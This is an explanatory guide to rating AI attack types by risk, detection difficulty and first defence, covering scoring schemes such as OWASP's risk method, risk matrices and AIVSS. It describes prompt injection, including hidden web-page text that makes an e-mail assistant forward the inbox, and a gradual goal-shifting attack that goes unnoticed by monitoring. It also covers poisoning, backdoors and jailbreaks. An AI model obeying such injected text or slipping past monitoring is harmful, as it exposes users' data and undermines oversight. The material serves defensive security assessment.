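# Comparing AI attack types by risk, detection difficulty and first defence

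## The six attack types and what a rating claims

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with deliberate attacks on systems built around machine-learning models, and with attacks in which criminals use such models. Guidance often comes as a table comparing several types of attack, with a risk level, a detection difficulty and a recommended first defence for each. The types are commonly prompt injection, poisoning, deepfakes, extraction, adversarial inputs and supply-chain attacks.

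Two kinds of system appear often in these tables. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind a chatbot, is trained on text and produces text in reply to an input. An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by sending e-mail or running code. Most current agents are built around an LLM, so an attack that makes a chatbot produce harmful text may also cause an agent to take harmful actions.

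Attackers differ in how much of a system they can reach. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), which analyses 93 attacks from incident databases and the research literature, uses the field's three usual levels of access. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer can. With white-box access, the attacker can read or change the model or its training data. Grey-box access lies between the two. For example, the attacker might know the model's general design but not its contents.

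### The six types

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its developer or user. It happens while the system is in use, and the attacker needs only a way to get text into the model's input. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads. For example, a web page might contain an instruction in white lettering to forward the user's inbox, which an e-mail assistant reads and follows while summarising the page.

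Poisoning means planting or altering a model's training data, or altering its weights (the numbers set during training), to change its behaviour. It belongs to the training stage, and the attacker needs write access to the data or the weights. In an example from Foundjem and colleagues, someone slips spam labelled as legitimate mail into a spam filter's training data, and the finished filter then lets spam through. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and poisoning is a common way to plant one.

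A supply-chain attack compromises a component that an AI system takes from others, such as a package, model file, dataset or plug-in. The attack happens at the delivery stage. The attacker needs access to the supplier's systems, or just an account on a public site where developers download components. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) cites a 2022 case at PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, where a compromised dependency exposed developers' SSH keys, which they use to log in to servers.

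An adversarial input is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. The attacker takes a genuine input x and looks for a change δ, no larger than some small limit ε, that makes the model wrong about x + δ. The attacker needs one particular wrong answer in a targeted attack, but any wrong answer will do in an untargeted one. The attack happens while the model is in use, and black-box access can be enough, though knowledge of the model makes the search easier. In one case collected by Foundjem and colleagues, three small stickers on the road at an intersection could make Tesla's Autopilot swerve into the wrong lane.

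Extraction means using a model's answers to copy the model or to recover data it was trained on. It also happens while the model is in use, and ordinary customer access is often enough. A firm might subscribe to a rival's translation service, send it millions of sentences and train its own system on the translations.

A deepfake is synthetic audio, video or images that imitate a real person or event to deceive. The attacker needs some recordings of the person and a way to reach the victim, such as a telephone number, but does not need access to the victim's computers. Foundjem and colleagues cite a $35 million bank theft in which, according to police, fraudsters cloned a company director's voice.

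Deepfakes fit poorly with the other five attack types because they usually deceive people, whereas the others attack AI systems. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes eleven major attacks on AI systems, and deepfakes are not among them. Foundjem and colleagues do include voice cloning, but they count DeepVoice, a speech-synthesis model, among the models that attackers targeted, even though in voice fraud the model is the fraudster's tool and the target is the person who answers the phone.

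A single table therefore mixes two kinds of risk. A company that runs no AI can still lose money to a deepfake, and how much it stands to lose depends mostly on how it approves payments. A company's exposure to extraction depends on whether it has a model worth copying. Some deepfakes do deceive a model, such as a synthetic face shown to an automatic identity check. But they usually deceive people, so a table's author should mark the deepfake row as a risk to people and procedures. Otherwise a reader may take "deepfakes: high, extraction: medium" as a comparison of two weaknesses in the same system.

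### Where the types overlap

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are the two attack types people most often confuse. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) separates them by what the attacker achieves. Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to break its safety policies, for example by giving instructions it should refuse to give. Prompt injection means getting the model, or the application around it, to treat the attacker's content as instructions, which may lead to stolen data or a misused tool even if the model produces no forbidden text. The two overlap because an injection can aim to jailbreak the model. The user is typically the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection.

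Some sources don't separate prompt injection from jailbreaking. Foundjem and colleagues treat "jail-break / prompt injection" as one threat family, and Kiribuchi and colleagues match their prompt-injection category to both the injection and the jailbreak entries in ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Anyone who borrows a success or detection rate for a prompt-injection row has to check which of the two the researchers tested.

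A poisoned model that arrives through a supply chain belongs to two types, because "poisoning" describes what the attacker did to the model and "supply chain" describes how it reached the victim. Kiribuchi and colleagues map model poisoning to both "Poison ML Model" and "ML Supply Chain Compromise: Model" in ATLAS, and data poisoning has a similar double entry. An author who counts incidents for each row can easily count such a case twice. A workable rule is to classify the case by where the organisation could have stopped it. Tampering with data inside the organisation's own training process goes under poisoning, while a finished component that arrived already altered goes under supply chain, with a note that it was poisoned.

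The word "poisoning" is also used more broadly than its definition allows. Natanzi and Tang point out that writers apply it to pretraining data, documents a system looks up, tool descriptions, an agent's stored memory and even monitoring logs. Under the definitions here, a planted document that carries instructions is an indirect prompt injection if the system only looks it up, because the model reads the document but is not trained on it. In the attack that Arif and colleagues call "conjunctive poisoning", a malicious developer publishes a harmless model with a doctored wrapper (the script that prepares the model's inputs and formats its outputs) and a matching settings file. This attack belongs under supply-chain attacks in a six-type table because it does not alter training data or weights.

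Extraction covers two attacks that harm different parties. Copying a model harms its owner, who paid to build it. Recovering training data harms the people or firms whose information the data held, and the model's owner may be the last to learn of it. Kiribuchi and colleagues treat model extraction as one attack and put the recovery of information about training data in a separate group of six, ranging from membership inference, which establishes only whether a given record was in the training set, to data extraction. The two attacks also differ technically. An attacker needs broad coverage to copy a model's general behaviour; Foundjem and colleagues cite studies in which copies of commercial models reached over 90% of the original's accuracy on later tasks after ten million to a hundred million queries. According to Natanzi and Tang, recovering a memorised passage works best on text that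 is rare, duplicated or over-represented in the training data. A table with room for seven rows should list the two attacks separately, because a single entry for "extraction" hides these differences.

Real attacks combine types. Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who plants an indirect injection in a document store, disguises it with unusual Unicode characters, and uses it to leak the system's hidden instructions and trigger a tool with too many privileges. Kiribuchi and colleagues criticise the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for giving model poisoning three separate identifiers, according to the type of system and the attacker's objective. Their own simpler list sorts attacks by technical method alone. Either scheme is acceptable, but an author has to sort by one principle throughout, or the rows will overlap in ways the ratings cannot show.

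### What one row claims

A row of the usual kind looks like this:

| Attack | Risk level | Detection difficulty | First-line defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Critical | Hard to detect | Filter inputs |

Each of the three short entries needs different evidence. "Critical" means that attackers strike a system often enough, and do enough harm when they succeed, to justify the top grade. Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. They add that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. "Critical" is therefore too vague to be right or wrong until the author names the kind of system.

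A "hard to detect" rating is a claim about how well detectors perform. Checking it requires both the share of real attacks that a detector flags and the share of harmless items it flags by mistake, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. One also needs to know when the attack is detected, since "detected" can mean that an engineer found a backdoor before release or that an investigator found it after a theft, too late to prevent it.

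"Filter inputs" means that an organisation which can put only one measure in place first should choose this one. But an input filter works by detecting attacks, so if prompt injection really is hard to detect, as its rating implies, the filter will let much of it through. Filtering may still be a good first choice, since a filter can be cheap and stop crude attempts, but the author needs to explain why.

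Evidence for one entry does not carry over to another. If researchers find that an injected instruction works in nine attempts out of ten, they have learned how readily the model follows such instructions, but not how often criminals try the attack or whether a monitor would have noticed it.

### Two published tables that disagree

A rating in the detection column may reflect little more than which paper it was copied from, as poisoning shows. Arif and colleagues compare their attack with five earlier classes in a table whose last column is headed "Detectable Offline". The entry is "Yes" for data poisoning, model backdoors and prompt injection, "Partially" for attacks through tool descriptions, and "No" for attacks on templates and for their own attack. A table by Foundjem and colleagues covers prompt injection, code-level backdoors and "training-stage exploits", which include data poisoning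 and backdoors planted during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). They write that these exploits are "harder to detect and may survive alignment efforts".

Neither entry comes from a test of detectors on poisoned data or backdoored models, and the table has only one citation for each earlier attack class. Arif and colleagues do not define "offline" in their main text. It most likely means inspecting stored files before the system runs, which makes sense for a dataset or a file of weights. It makes much less sense for prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrives during use, according to the same table's "Timing" column.

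Arif and colleagues tested only the wrapper attack. On five recent models, the manipulated output came through at rates between 0.91 and 1.00 without a defence, and mostly between 0.68 and 0.82 after each of four defences. These are attack success rates, and they are for a different attack. The "No" for their own method holds only for someone who examines the files one at a time, because they report that a digital signature over the whole bundle, including the wrapper and settings file, blocks the attack by construction.

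Foundjem and colleagues put "harder to detect" in their table's "Rationale" column, which explains why they chose each category for a ranking of language models by vulnerability. The ranking score combines attack success rates with a severity rating for training-stage exploits, but doesn't include detection rates. Elsewhere in the paper, they group vulnerabilities by stealth, using measures of how well attacks evade defences. They find that poisoning incidents range from noisy attacks to well-hidden backdoors, so any single detectability label for all poisoning, including their own, fits poorly.

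The two tables do not strictly contradict each other, because an attack can be detectable offline and still be harder to detect than prompt injection. The conflict arises when someone puts "possible to find in stored files" and "harder to find than other attacks" in one column called "detection difficulty". Both entries are the judgement of informed researchers, so they are reasonable starting guesses, but if an author has no other evidence, the right entry for poisoning is "not established".

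Filling that cell properly takes several steps in a fixed order. Whoever compiles or checks a table first fixes the scales, so that "critical" and "hard" mean the same in every row. They then estimate how often each attack happens and succeeds and how much damage it does, which together give the risk level. Next, they collect detection results for each attack type, counting false alarms as well as hits. Only then can they choose a first defence, because the choice depends on what the detectors miss. Finally, they combine the ratings for one particular organisation, taking into account its systems, data and procedures.

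## Choosing scales for risk, detection difficulty and priority

Guidance usually defines risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. The product has a clear meaning when both are real quantities. If likelihood is the number of successful attacks per year and impact is the average loss from one of them, the product is the expected annual loss, in money per year:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × loss per success

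Suppose a company receives 200 prompt-injection attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $20,000. Two attacks succeed in an average year, so the expected annual loss is $40,000.

Where the figures exist, expected annual loss is the best scale for comparing attack types, because it puts the losses from a deepfake fraud and a copied model in the same unit. However, it doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A loss of $1 million every year and a loss of $100 million once a century have the same expected annual loss, but the second could bankrupt a company that would survive the first. An author who uses this scale should therefore also give the worst plausible single loss.

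The larger difficulty is that the figures are often missing. Few organisations know how many injected documents reached their systems last year, let alone how many worked, so most authors use grades instead of figures.

### Grades in place of money

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has a widely used grading method called the Risk Rating Methodology. A tester scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9. Four describe the attackers: their skill, motive, opportunity and number. The other four describe the weakness: how easy it is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how well known it is, and how likely the organisation is to detect an exploit. The likelihood is the average of the eight scores.

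The tester then averages four impact factors in the same way. There are two sets to choose from. The technical set covers loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability, and the business set covers financial damage, reputation, non-compliance and privacy. An average below 3 is low, one from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and anything higher is high. A grid turns the two grades into a severity:

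| Impact | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Note | Low | Medium |

The choice between technical and business impact can change an attack's severity from High to Low. In OWASP's example, the likelihood is 4.375 (medium) and the technical impact is 7.25 (high), which gives a severity of High. The business impact of the same attack is only 2.25 (low), which gives a severity of Low. OWASP recommends using business impact whenever it is available, but a general table cannot include it because it differs between companies.

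Averaging also hides extreme values. A deepfake fraud might bankrupt a company (9) but do little to its reputation (1), involve a minor compliance violation (2) and expose one person's data (3). The average is 3.75, so the business impact is rated "medium" even though the company would go bankrupt. OWASP lets users add factors, change scores and give some factors more weight, and a company facing this kind of fraud should do so. OWASP also suggests adjusting the scores until the results match those of a team of experts. That makes the ratings more consistent, but their agreement with the experts is then no evidence that they are right.

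Including OWASP's detection factor in the risk level also counts detection twice if the table has a separate column for detection difficulty. OWASP scores an exploit 1 if the application actively detects it, 3 if someone reviews the logs, 8 if logs exist but nobody reviews them, and 9 if there are no logs. Moving this factor from 1 to 9 raises the average of the eight factors by only one point, but that can be enough to cross from medium to high. It is cleaner to leave the factor out of the risk level, because detection mostly reduces the damage an attack does once it has begun, and the scale measures whether logs exist rather than whether anyone could recognise the attack in them.

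### Why multiplied ranks mislead

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for listing the ways a product or process can fail and deciding which to deal with first. Its risk score deliberately includes how hard each failure is to detect. A team grades each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a detection grade of 10 means hardest to detect. Multiplying the three grades gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. This number seems well suited to comparing attacks because it combines harm, frequency and detectability.

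On that scale, an attack with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection grade of 5 has the same product, 100, as one with grades of 4, 5 and 5. The method therefore ranks a rare catastrophe equal to a regular nuisance, even though their expected losses can differ. As an illustration, severity 10 might mean a loss of $10 million and severity 4 a loss of $20,000, while occurrence 2 might mean once in a hundred years and occurrence 5 once a year. The first attack's expected annual loss would then be $100,000, five times the second's $20,000.

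This happens because the grades are ordinal, meaning they put things in order without fixing the distance between them. Severity 10 is worse than severity 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the grades treats it as if it were. If the team relabelled its severity levels 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, keeping them in the same order, the products would rank the attacks differently. The thousand possible combinations of grades also yield only 120 different products, so the products distinguish between attacks less finely than the number of combinations suggests.

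The error is common outside AI security too. Wolters Kluwer, an information-services company, finds it in an example matrix from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety guidance, where the numbers imply that a "remote/hazardous" risk is twice as great as an "improbable/major" one.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

A grid such as OWASP's avoids multiplying ranks, since its author simply decides what goes in each cell. But grids, usually called risk matrices, have troubles of their own. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, set out four of them:

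- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example under 10%, and it may give the same rating to risks of very different size.
- A matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.
- Its categories are not a sound basis for dividing a budget among countermeasures.
- Grading severity and frequency takes subjective judgement, so two users may rate the same risks in opposite order.

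OWASP's grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the likelihood bands are thirds, so that low is under 33% a year and high is over 67%, and the impact bands split at $1 million and $2 million. An attack with a 30% chance a year of costing $2.9 million has low likelihood and high impact, which the grid rates Medium. An attack with a 70% chance a year of costing $1.1 million has high likelihood and medium impact, which it rates High. The first attack has the lower rating even though its expected annual loss is $870,000, compared with $770,000 for the second.

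Cox claims that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. For example, suppose a matrix splits likelihood at 50% a year and loss at $500,000, and rates an attack Low if both are below the line and Medium if one is above it. One attack has a 60% chance of losing $150,000, a second has a 40% chance of losing $350,000, and a third has a 15% chance of losing $600,000. The matrix rates the second attack Low and the other two Medium. But the second has the largest expected loss, at $140,000 compared with $90,000 for each of the others, so tossing a coin to rank each pair would do better on average.

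AI attacks may well follow this pattern: crude injection attempts are frequent and do little harm, while a serious supply-chain compromise is rare and expensive. But Cox's results depend on how the risks are distributed. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that part of his argument assumes probabilities and impacts are independent and evenly distributed, so his 10% figure does not measure the accuracy of any particular security table.

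Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, defends matrices. He accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data. In another reply, he objects that Cox's paper contains only one table defining consequences, a poor one, and that it groups probabilities without properly describing likelihood. Better definitions would help with the subjective grading, but they would not correct the ranking, because the matrix ranks the attacks in the examples above wrongly even though the bands are precise.

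Later reviewers mostly agreed with Cox. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) endorses his case. A review in JPT, the petroleum engineers' magazine, selected 30 papers that recommend matrices as best practice and listed further defects, including centring bias, which is people's tendency to pick grades from the middle of a scale.

So a matrix is reasonable for displaying judgements but a poor basis for deciding how to spend money. A partial fix is to make each likelihood band and each loss band cover values ten times those of the band below. An author can then validly add the two grades, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities. The result is still coarse, since a chance between 10% and 100% a year combined with a loss between $10,000 and $100,000 covers expected losses from $1,000 to $100,000 a year. But every reader can see that each step on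 the scale means a tenfold increase.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a scale for jailbreaks that adds severity and likelihood scores, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Its four components each run from 0 to 3, and the most important is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Adding the scores avoids the earlier problem only if each step multiplies the risk by about the same amount. The scale's moving baseline is worth copying. It changes as models improve, so a grade means little without a date. The Forum advises against relying on this first version while it collects comments.

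### Scoring a vulnerability with AIVSS

Security teams use a standard score for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how badly an exploit would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. Several researchers have tried to score AI attacks the same way.

Established vulnerability scoring methods do not separate the attack types well. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks on LLMs, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model extraction, with CVSS, the OWASP method and two other established schemes. Three LLMs proposed the scores and people checked them. The scores varied little between attack types, but they can vary between methods. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of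 threats to LLM-based systems, rated the same threats with CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP method, and where the levels differed, OWASP's was usually higher. If one row of a table takes its rating from CVSS and another from OWASP, the difference between them may therefore come from the methods rather than the attacks.

Some of these scores are also borrowed from similar software flaws. CVSS scores usually belong to entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, but many attacks on LLMs have no entry. For these attacks, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) takes values from catalogued flaws with a similar attack surface and preconditions, and records the reasons for each choice. Recording the reasons is honest practice, but the scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because they depend on which flaws were chosen for comparison.

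OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adapts CVSS to agents. Version 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced on 19 March, appears to be the latest as of early October 2026. The idea is that an agent's abilities amplify an ordinary flaw. OWASP starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and fills part of the gap between that score and 10:

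uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up ten properties of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, because a demonstrated prompt injection is often just text that anyone can reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated.

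One of OWASP's ten worked scenarios is a prompt injection. Over a long exchange, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring. The attack is difficult and the harm small, so the CVSS score is only 2.1. OWASP grades the assistant as follows:

| Factor | What earns a full point | Grade here |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production without human approval | 0.5 |
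| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts drive its plans and tools | 1 |
| Context | Decides from broad signals about its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves variably, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Remembers across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Switches roles or crosses customer boundaries | 0 |
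| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changes its tools, control flow or code | 1 |

The factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and with no mitigation the final score is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1. Under the CVSS severity bands, this raises the flaw from Low to High. In such a case, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory, instead of concentrating on the flaw. Limiting the assistant's memory to one session would reduce the persistence factor to 0.5 and the score to 6.7, which is Medium.

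A disagreement between graders could have the same effect. OWASP gives this assistant a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goal. Under OWASP's definitions, though, an agent gets a full point only if it can alter its tools, control flow or code, and half a point if it can change only its prompts or configuration. A grader who gave this assistant half a point would again get a score of 6.7, which would make this prompt injection Medium instead of High.

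The mitigation factor matters even more. Once an assessor accepts that the mitigations are strong, no score can exceed 6.7, so every attack is rated Medium or below. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor provisional. Its contributors agreed on the value without measuring how much strong mitigations help, and they expect to adjust it as organisations report data.

OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, and tells users not to average them and to treat scores within one severity band as equal. That leaves only two levels for comparing the ten scenarios, since seven are Critical and three are High. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores all fall between 7.1 and 10.0, which is the range compression that Cox described. Spektion, a security vendor, complains that AIVSS is hard to adopt and that its scores are hard to keep current as AI tools change. Spektion also claims that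 AIVSS needs a published CVE to start from, but OWASP's own scenarios start from hypothetical flaws.

The score also depends on the version used. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an August analysis of an agent payment protocol, still uses version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. Assuming the same factor grades, the prompt injection above would score 4.2 under that formula instead of 7.1.

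#### A score for a case, not for an attack type

AIVSS scores a vulnerability in a particular deployment rather than an attack type, so no single score describes every prompt injection. OWASP's scenarios include the drifting assistant and another prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds instructions to an agent that can generate code and reach internal systems. The second scenario has a CVSS score of 9.4, compared with 2.1 for the drifting assistant, and an AIVSS score of 9.9.

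Scores for supply-chain attacks vary just as much. OWASP's scenario, in which a compromised library takes over the host as soon as the agent starts, has a CVSS score of 9.3. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a study of add-on "skills" for agents, supply-chain problems have a mean CVSS score of 2.30, below the 3.57 for prompt injection. *SkillVetBench* attributes the low figure to dependencies that arrive only while the skill runs, which a static score cannot capture. Supply-chain attacks could therefore rank at the top or bottom of a table, depending on which source's score is used.

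Another limit of OWASP's scoring is that a deepfake victim can't use the score to decide what to change. In OWASP's scenario, which scores 9.3, a criminal uses a faked identity to extort a chief executive. The autonomy, tools and opacity that OWASP grades there belong to the criminal's system. In most of the other scenarios, OWASP applies the same formula to the victim's own agent, which the victim could restrict.

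An author who still wants one risk level per attack type has to name a reference system. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (2017) is a precedent, rating each category of web weakness by its typical risk to a typical web application. The companion page, OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017), adds that readers must consider their own attackers and business impacts. For an AI table, "an agent that reads outside e-mail and can send replies" is a usable reference system.

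### Detection difficulty in four questions

Detection difficulty is how hard it is to notice an attack in time to prevent or limit the harm, without too many false alarms. It has no standard scale. Readers can check a rating when its author answers four questions.

Detection difficulty depends partly on what the defender can inspect. A company that trains its own model can search the training data for poison, while a company that rents a model through an online service sees only its answers. The target of a telephone deepfake may have only a few seconds of compressed audio to examine.

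Detection difficulty depends partly on when the inspection happens. A developer may have weeks to examine a model before release, while a filter has to check an incoming document before the agent acts on it. Finding an attack afterwards still counts as detection if some of the harm can still be limited. For example, a bank may be able to recall a payment an hour later, but a company cannot undo the theft of a customer list.

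A specialist with white-box access, an automatic filter and an accounts clerk have very different chances of spotting the same attack. If a research team needed access to the weights to detect an attack, their published result does not make the attack "easy to detect" for a customer without that access.

A detector's detection rate (the share of real attacks it flags) depends on what false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items it flags) is accepted. Every detector raises an alarm above some threshold, and lowering that threshold raises both rates.

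The "Detectable Offline" column of Arif and colleagues partly covers the questions of what and when, but not who or at what false-alarm rate. An author who has all four answers can use simple grades. "Easy" might mean that the named defender catches most attacks before serious harm, with a number of alerts its staff can handle, "moderate" that it catches only some of them or catches them late, and "hard" that it catches few. If no test provides the answers, the entry stays "not established". The author should fix the cut-offs before looking at results, to avoid the temptation to choose ones that suit a favoured product.

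### False alarms and the base rate

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends more than most people expect on the base rate, which is the share of examined items that are attacks.

Suppose a company's assistant reads 10,000 documents, one of which contains a malicious instruction. The detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average it flags 0.95 of the one malicious document, and 1% of the 9,999 harmless ones, which is 99.99. That makes about 101 alerts, of which 0.94% are real. In general, with detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and base rate b:

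share of alerts that are real = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. Even if a detector caught every attack, less than 1% of its alerts would be real, because harmless documents trigger nearly all of the alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% helps far more, because it leaves about 11 alerts, roughly 9% of which are real.

The formula also explains why a detector can do well in a test but poorly in deployment. Researchers often test a detector on a set in which half the items are attacks. On such a set, 99% of this detector's alerts would be real. In the company's document store, the same detector's figure falls below 1% because attacks are much rarer there. A table's author should therefore take the detection rate and false-alarm rate from a test and recalculate the share of real alerts for the reader's base rate. If that base rate is unknown,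 as it usually is, the author can calculate the share for one attack in 1,000 items and for one in 100,000 to show how much it varies with the base rate.

A detector whose alerts are mostly false can still be worth running. If each alert takes five minutes to check, 101 alerts take about eight and a half hours, roughly one working day. Assuming that day costs $500 and the reviewer recognises the real attack, the detector prevents an average of $19,000 in losses when a successful attack would cost $20,000. If an attack would cost only $300, the company spends $500 to prevent an average loss of $285. The detector is harder to justify if the system blocks flagged documents automatically, because it then blocks about a hundred harmless documents for each malicious one.

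### Priority as loss averted per unit of cost

That comparison of savings with costs is what the last column of a table, the first-line defence, should rest on. A defence's priority is the loss it averts per unit of cost:

priority = (expected annual loss without the defence − expected annual loss with it) ÷ annual cost of the defence

The cost of a defence includes the purchase price, staff time and business lost to false alarms. An organisation can spread a one-off cost over the years it expects to use the defence.

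By this measure, the attack with the highest risk is not always the one to defend against first. Suppose prompt injection costs a company an expected $500,000 a year, and the best available filter costs $50,000 a year and prevents 5% of the loss. The filter saves $25,000, or 50 cents per dollar spent. Deepfake payment fraud costs the same company an expected $100,000 a year, and a rule that staff must call back on a known number costs $5,000 a year and prevents 80% of the loss. The rule saves $80,000, or $16 per dollar spent. The company should start with the call-back rule, even though prompt injection is five times the risk, and keep looking for a better defence against prompt injection.

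OWASP generally recommends the opposite, fixing the most severe risks first, because fixing less important ones does not help the overall risk profile even when it is cheap. That rule goes wrong in the example, where the cheap measure removes $80,000 of expected loss and the expensive one removes $25,000. It works when every risk has an equally good remedy at a similar price, which is doubtful for attacks as different as these. OWASP makes an exception for cost, citing the case of a $100,000 control that would take 50 years to pay for itself by preventing $2,000 of fraud a year. It adds that damage to the organisation's reputation could change the decision.

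A very cheap measure can have a high ratio while averting almost nothing, so an organisation that can afford only one defence should also compare the total amount each option would avert. An organisation that a single attack could bankrupt may reasonably pay more for protection than the expected loss justifies, much as people buy insurance.

A single defence can also limit several attacks. Removing an agent's permission to send files outside the company reduces the harm from both prompt injection and a compromised plug-in, so its savings belong in both rows, but its cost counts only once. When two defences address the same attack, the second saves less than it would alone. If the first cuts a $100,000 loss by 80%, a second that stops 80% of the remainder saves only $16,000. Priorities therefore need recalculating after each choice.

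When loss figures are missing, an author can still calculate how large the losses must be to justify a defence's cost. A rule that costs $5,000 and stops 80% of payment fraud pays for itself if the expected fraud exceeds $6,250 a year. A finance director who cannot say whether the figure is $50,000 or $500,000 may still be quite sure that it exceeds $6,250, which is enough to justify the rule.

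## Estimating how often each attack happens and succeeds

An attack's likelihood depends on how many attempts an organisation faces in a year and what share succeed. Published figures for either are rare, so researchers and security groups count recorded incidents, poll practitioners, search live content for attacks and run laboratory tests. OWASP combined an incident count with a poll for its 2026 list of the ten main risks to applications built on LLMs.

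### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* appeared in early August 2026. For earlier editions, hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most. For this one, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the security firm ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 held enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, or 14%, did not count towards the ranking.

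The practitioners' vote carried 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement. The incidents could still move a risk up or down when they differed sharply from the vote.

The ranks in the table come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security vendor Invicti. The descriptions draw on Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), a walkthrough of the document in a Taiwanese blog series. The last column matches OWASP's entries to the six attack types.

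| Rank (2025 rank) | Entry | What it covers | Attack type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | Prompt Injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour | Prompt injection |
| 2 (2) | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets and credentials | Extraction of training data, in part |
| 3 (6) | Excessive Agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | None |
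| 4 (3) | Supply Chain | Models, packages and datasets from outside | Supply-chain attacks |
| 5 (4) | Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with training, fine-tuning or embedding data | Poisoning |
| 6 (10) | Unbounded Consumption | Unlimited use of the model, including to copy it | Extraction of the model, in part |
| 7 (9) | Misinformation | Wrong output that people or programs act on | None |
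| 8 (7) | Hidden Context Exposure | Leaks of hidden instructions and settings | None |
| 9 (8) | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in how a system stores and looks up documents | None |
| 10 (5) | Improper Output Handling | Passing unchecked output to other software | None |

Supply-chain attacks and poisoning rank fourth and fifth. Each fell one place because Excessive Agency rose past them, so the drop isn't evidence that either became rarer. The two entries overlap, since a poisoned dataset from an outside supplier fits both. OWASP's poisoning entry also includes embedding data, the numerical form in which a system stores documents for later lookup, so it covers some planted documents that count here as indirect prompt injections.

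Extraction has no rank of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* groups model cloning with disrupted service and runaway costs under Unbounded Consumption. That entry rose four places because practitioners worry more about resources and cost, so its sixth place is weak evidence about model theft. Recovery of training data falls partly under Sensitive Information Disclosure, which also covers leaks that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot repeating a password that another user pasted into it.

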